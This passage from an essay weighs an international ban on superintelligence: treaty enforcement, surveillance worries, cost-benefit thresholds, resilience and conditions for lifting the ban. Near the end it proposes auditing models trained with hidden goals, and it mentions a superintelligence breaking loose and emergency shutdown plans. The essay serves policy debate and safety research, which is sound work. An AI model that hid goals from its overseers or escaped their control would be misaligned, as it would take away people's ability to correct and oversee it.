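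The same trend is the best reason to act now. An essay in Persuasion argues that governments can monitor work on superintelligence only while it requires a vast industrial effort, and that it may no longer require one within a few years. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models.

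A single country's ban would do little. Although a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls prohibition "a sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control, developers can usually get around a local ban by moving, as Aguirre (2025) points out in *Chapter 8*. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up.

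A failed ban could be worse than none. Suppose a ban removes 90 percent of the danger if it holds. If it fails, it *increases* the danger by half, because careful developers have stopped and a reckless one finishes first. If the chance that it holds is q, it removes a fraction

0.9q − 0.5(1 − q)

of the danger. On these invented figures, the ban does more harm than good unless q is above about 36 percent, and at 50 percent it removes only a fifth of the danger. Severity can't make up for weak evidence here. If the ban would raise the risk, a larger possible loss makes the ban worse.

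Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty would not rely on trust. Inspectors would track chips from the factory, and the coalition would use sanctions and, if those failed, other means to disrupt a forbidden project. That disruption could start a war with a nuclear power, so supporters have to count that risk against the treaty. A commentary from MIT suggests that China would join talks on AI, partly because its leaders probably fear instability themselves. But Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building, which the counsel could support on much weaker evidence.

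### Who would hold the power

Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, charges that people who warn of extinction have turned thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. The draft treaty gives her some grounds for this. Under it, governments would use intelligence gathering and interviews to check that thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of researchers were not working on forbidden topics. America and China would be the first members of the council in charge.

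Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse. They say that without a ban, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever built. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, shared control and openness about how governments use those powers. Their reply should persuade people who expect someone to build superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is impossible or many decades away, the ban would create new surveillance powers without preventing a greater concentration of power.

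### What people would give up

The harm from a ban depends on how much good superintelligence would do. About 62 million people die each year. The table shows how likely extinction would have to be to justify a ban, given the share of those deaths that superintelligence would prevent. It assumes that a ban removes 80 percent of the risk of extinction, that superintelligence would otherwise arrive immediately, and that only the eight billion people now alive count.

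| Share of deaths prevented | Threshold for a ten-year ban | Threshold for a thirty-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 100% | 10% | 29% |

The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent would justify a ban only in the first row. The 5 percent median from the survey of AI researchers would justify one in the first two rows, and Irving's 50 percent would justify one in all three. A superintelligence powerful enough to kill everyone might also be able to cure most diseases. Anyone who expects that benefit would move to a lower row, where a ban requires a higher estimate.

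Aguirre answers that people can build controllable AI tools that cure diseases without building superintelligence. If so, a ban gives up much less, and the first row may be about right. That answer applies better to a ban on superintelligence alone than to the draft treaty, whose limits would also stop companies from training general models much weaker than superintelligence.

The table compares a ban only with doing nothing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen want to slow development so that superintelligence arrives over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If this removed 60 percent of the danger at a quarter of the cost of a thirty-year ban, the threshold in the middle row would rise from 3 percent for choosing the ban over doing nothing to about 9 percent for choosing it over the slower path.

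Lind calls fear of extinction by AI "the new Covid panic". The comparison is a useful warning that precautions can do harm. Many governments closed schools within days in 2020, and some kept them closed for much of the following year, although children seldom became seriously ill. Pupils fell behind. If governments hurry to ban superintelligence, the ban could likewise outlast the reasons for it.

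Covid is a poor example of a false alarm, though. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people than usual died in the first two years. In March 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were taking drastic measures without reliable data. One of his rough scenarios had 10,000 American deaths, but more than a million Americans died. He was right that the data were poor, but when data are poor, people can miss a large danger as easily as a small one. Supporters of a ban would add that governments could correct their Covid policies as they learned, whereas a mistake about superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

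### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience spreads defences across society instead of depending on a single chokepoint, as a restriction on AI does. In their other essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recall that early computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage and that fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The main response was to make software safer, for example by paying people to report flaws and by testing programs automatically. Defenders came to rely on free tools that have long found flaws on a scale no unaided person could match.

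*AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. On its account, the harms to expect in that case are familiar ones such as inequality, and keeping powerful AI in a few hands could worsen them.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may be cheap to make and nearly impossible to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have an advantage while hospitals and power companies are still repairing their systems. This is a good reply if the attacker is a superintelligent machine, because resilience has so far succeeded only against attacks that left people able to learn and rebuild. But it does not show that a ban is the better use of effort against human attackers using weaker AI, the threat Kapoor and Narayanan mostly discuss.

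Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is not good at providing either. A government could pursue resilience and a ban together. Truby's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* proposes a UN-backed emergency plan, with agreed warning signs and shutdown measures, which would be useful with or without a prohibition.

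### When a ban would end

A permanent rule needs much stronger evidence than a temporary one. The 2025 statement and the draft treaty both propose a ban that could end if researchers learned to make superintelligence safe.

The statement requires both scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe and public support, which concerns whether people consent to the remaining risk. The requirement for public support resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that governments should not restrict people on the basis of disputed beliefs, but here it protects the public from companies that would act on a disputed belief that their systems are safe.

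"Broad scientific consensus" is a demanding standard. If it means that nine in ten experts agree, five dissenters among the agency's forty specialists could keep a ban in force. The thirty-one who now doubt the danger would be too few to lift the ban, and some of them think only that the danger is too vague to assess, not that developers will avoid it.

Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. They would also have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

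Researchers could build that record by training some models to have hidden goals and asking outside teams, who do not know which models have them, to find them. If the teams found all of 300 hidden goals, they could be 95 percent confident of missing fewer than about 1 percent of similar ones. The result would apply only to similar goals in similar models, so researchers would have to show that the methods still worked on each more capable generation. Nobody could train those generations under the draft treaty, so the ban might prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. The monitored project could solve this problem if it began during the ban, trained slightly more capable systems one at a time, and stopped whenever the teams missed a hidden goal.

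Evidence that the ban was failing could end it too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if inspectors found a secret project close to success, leaders would have to compare the danger from that project with the danger of building superintelligence themselves.

The treaty would also need a rule for cases where the evidence remains unclear. Supporters of the ban would have to keep making their case if it lapsed every five years unless governments renewed it, whereas developers would have to make the case for lifting it if it continued until governments voted to end it. The counsel would insist on regular renewal, while the head of licensing would worry that one failed negotiation could end the ban before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely.
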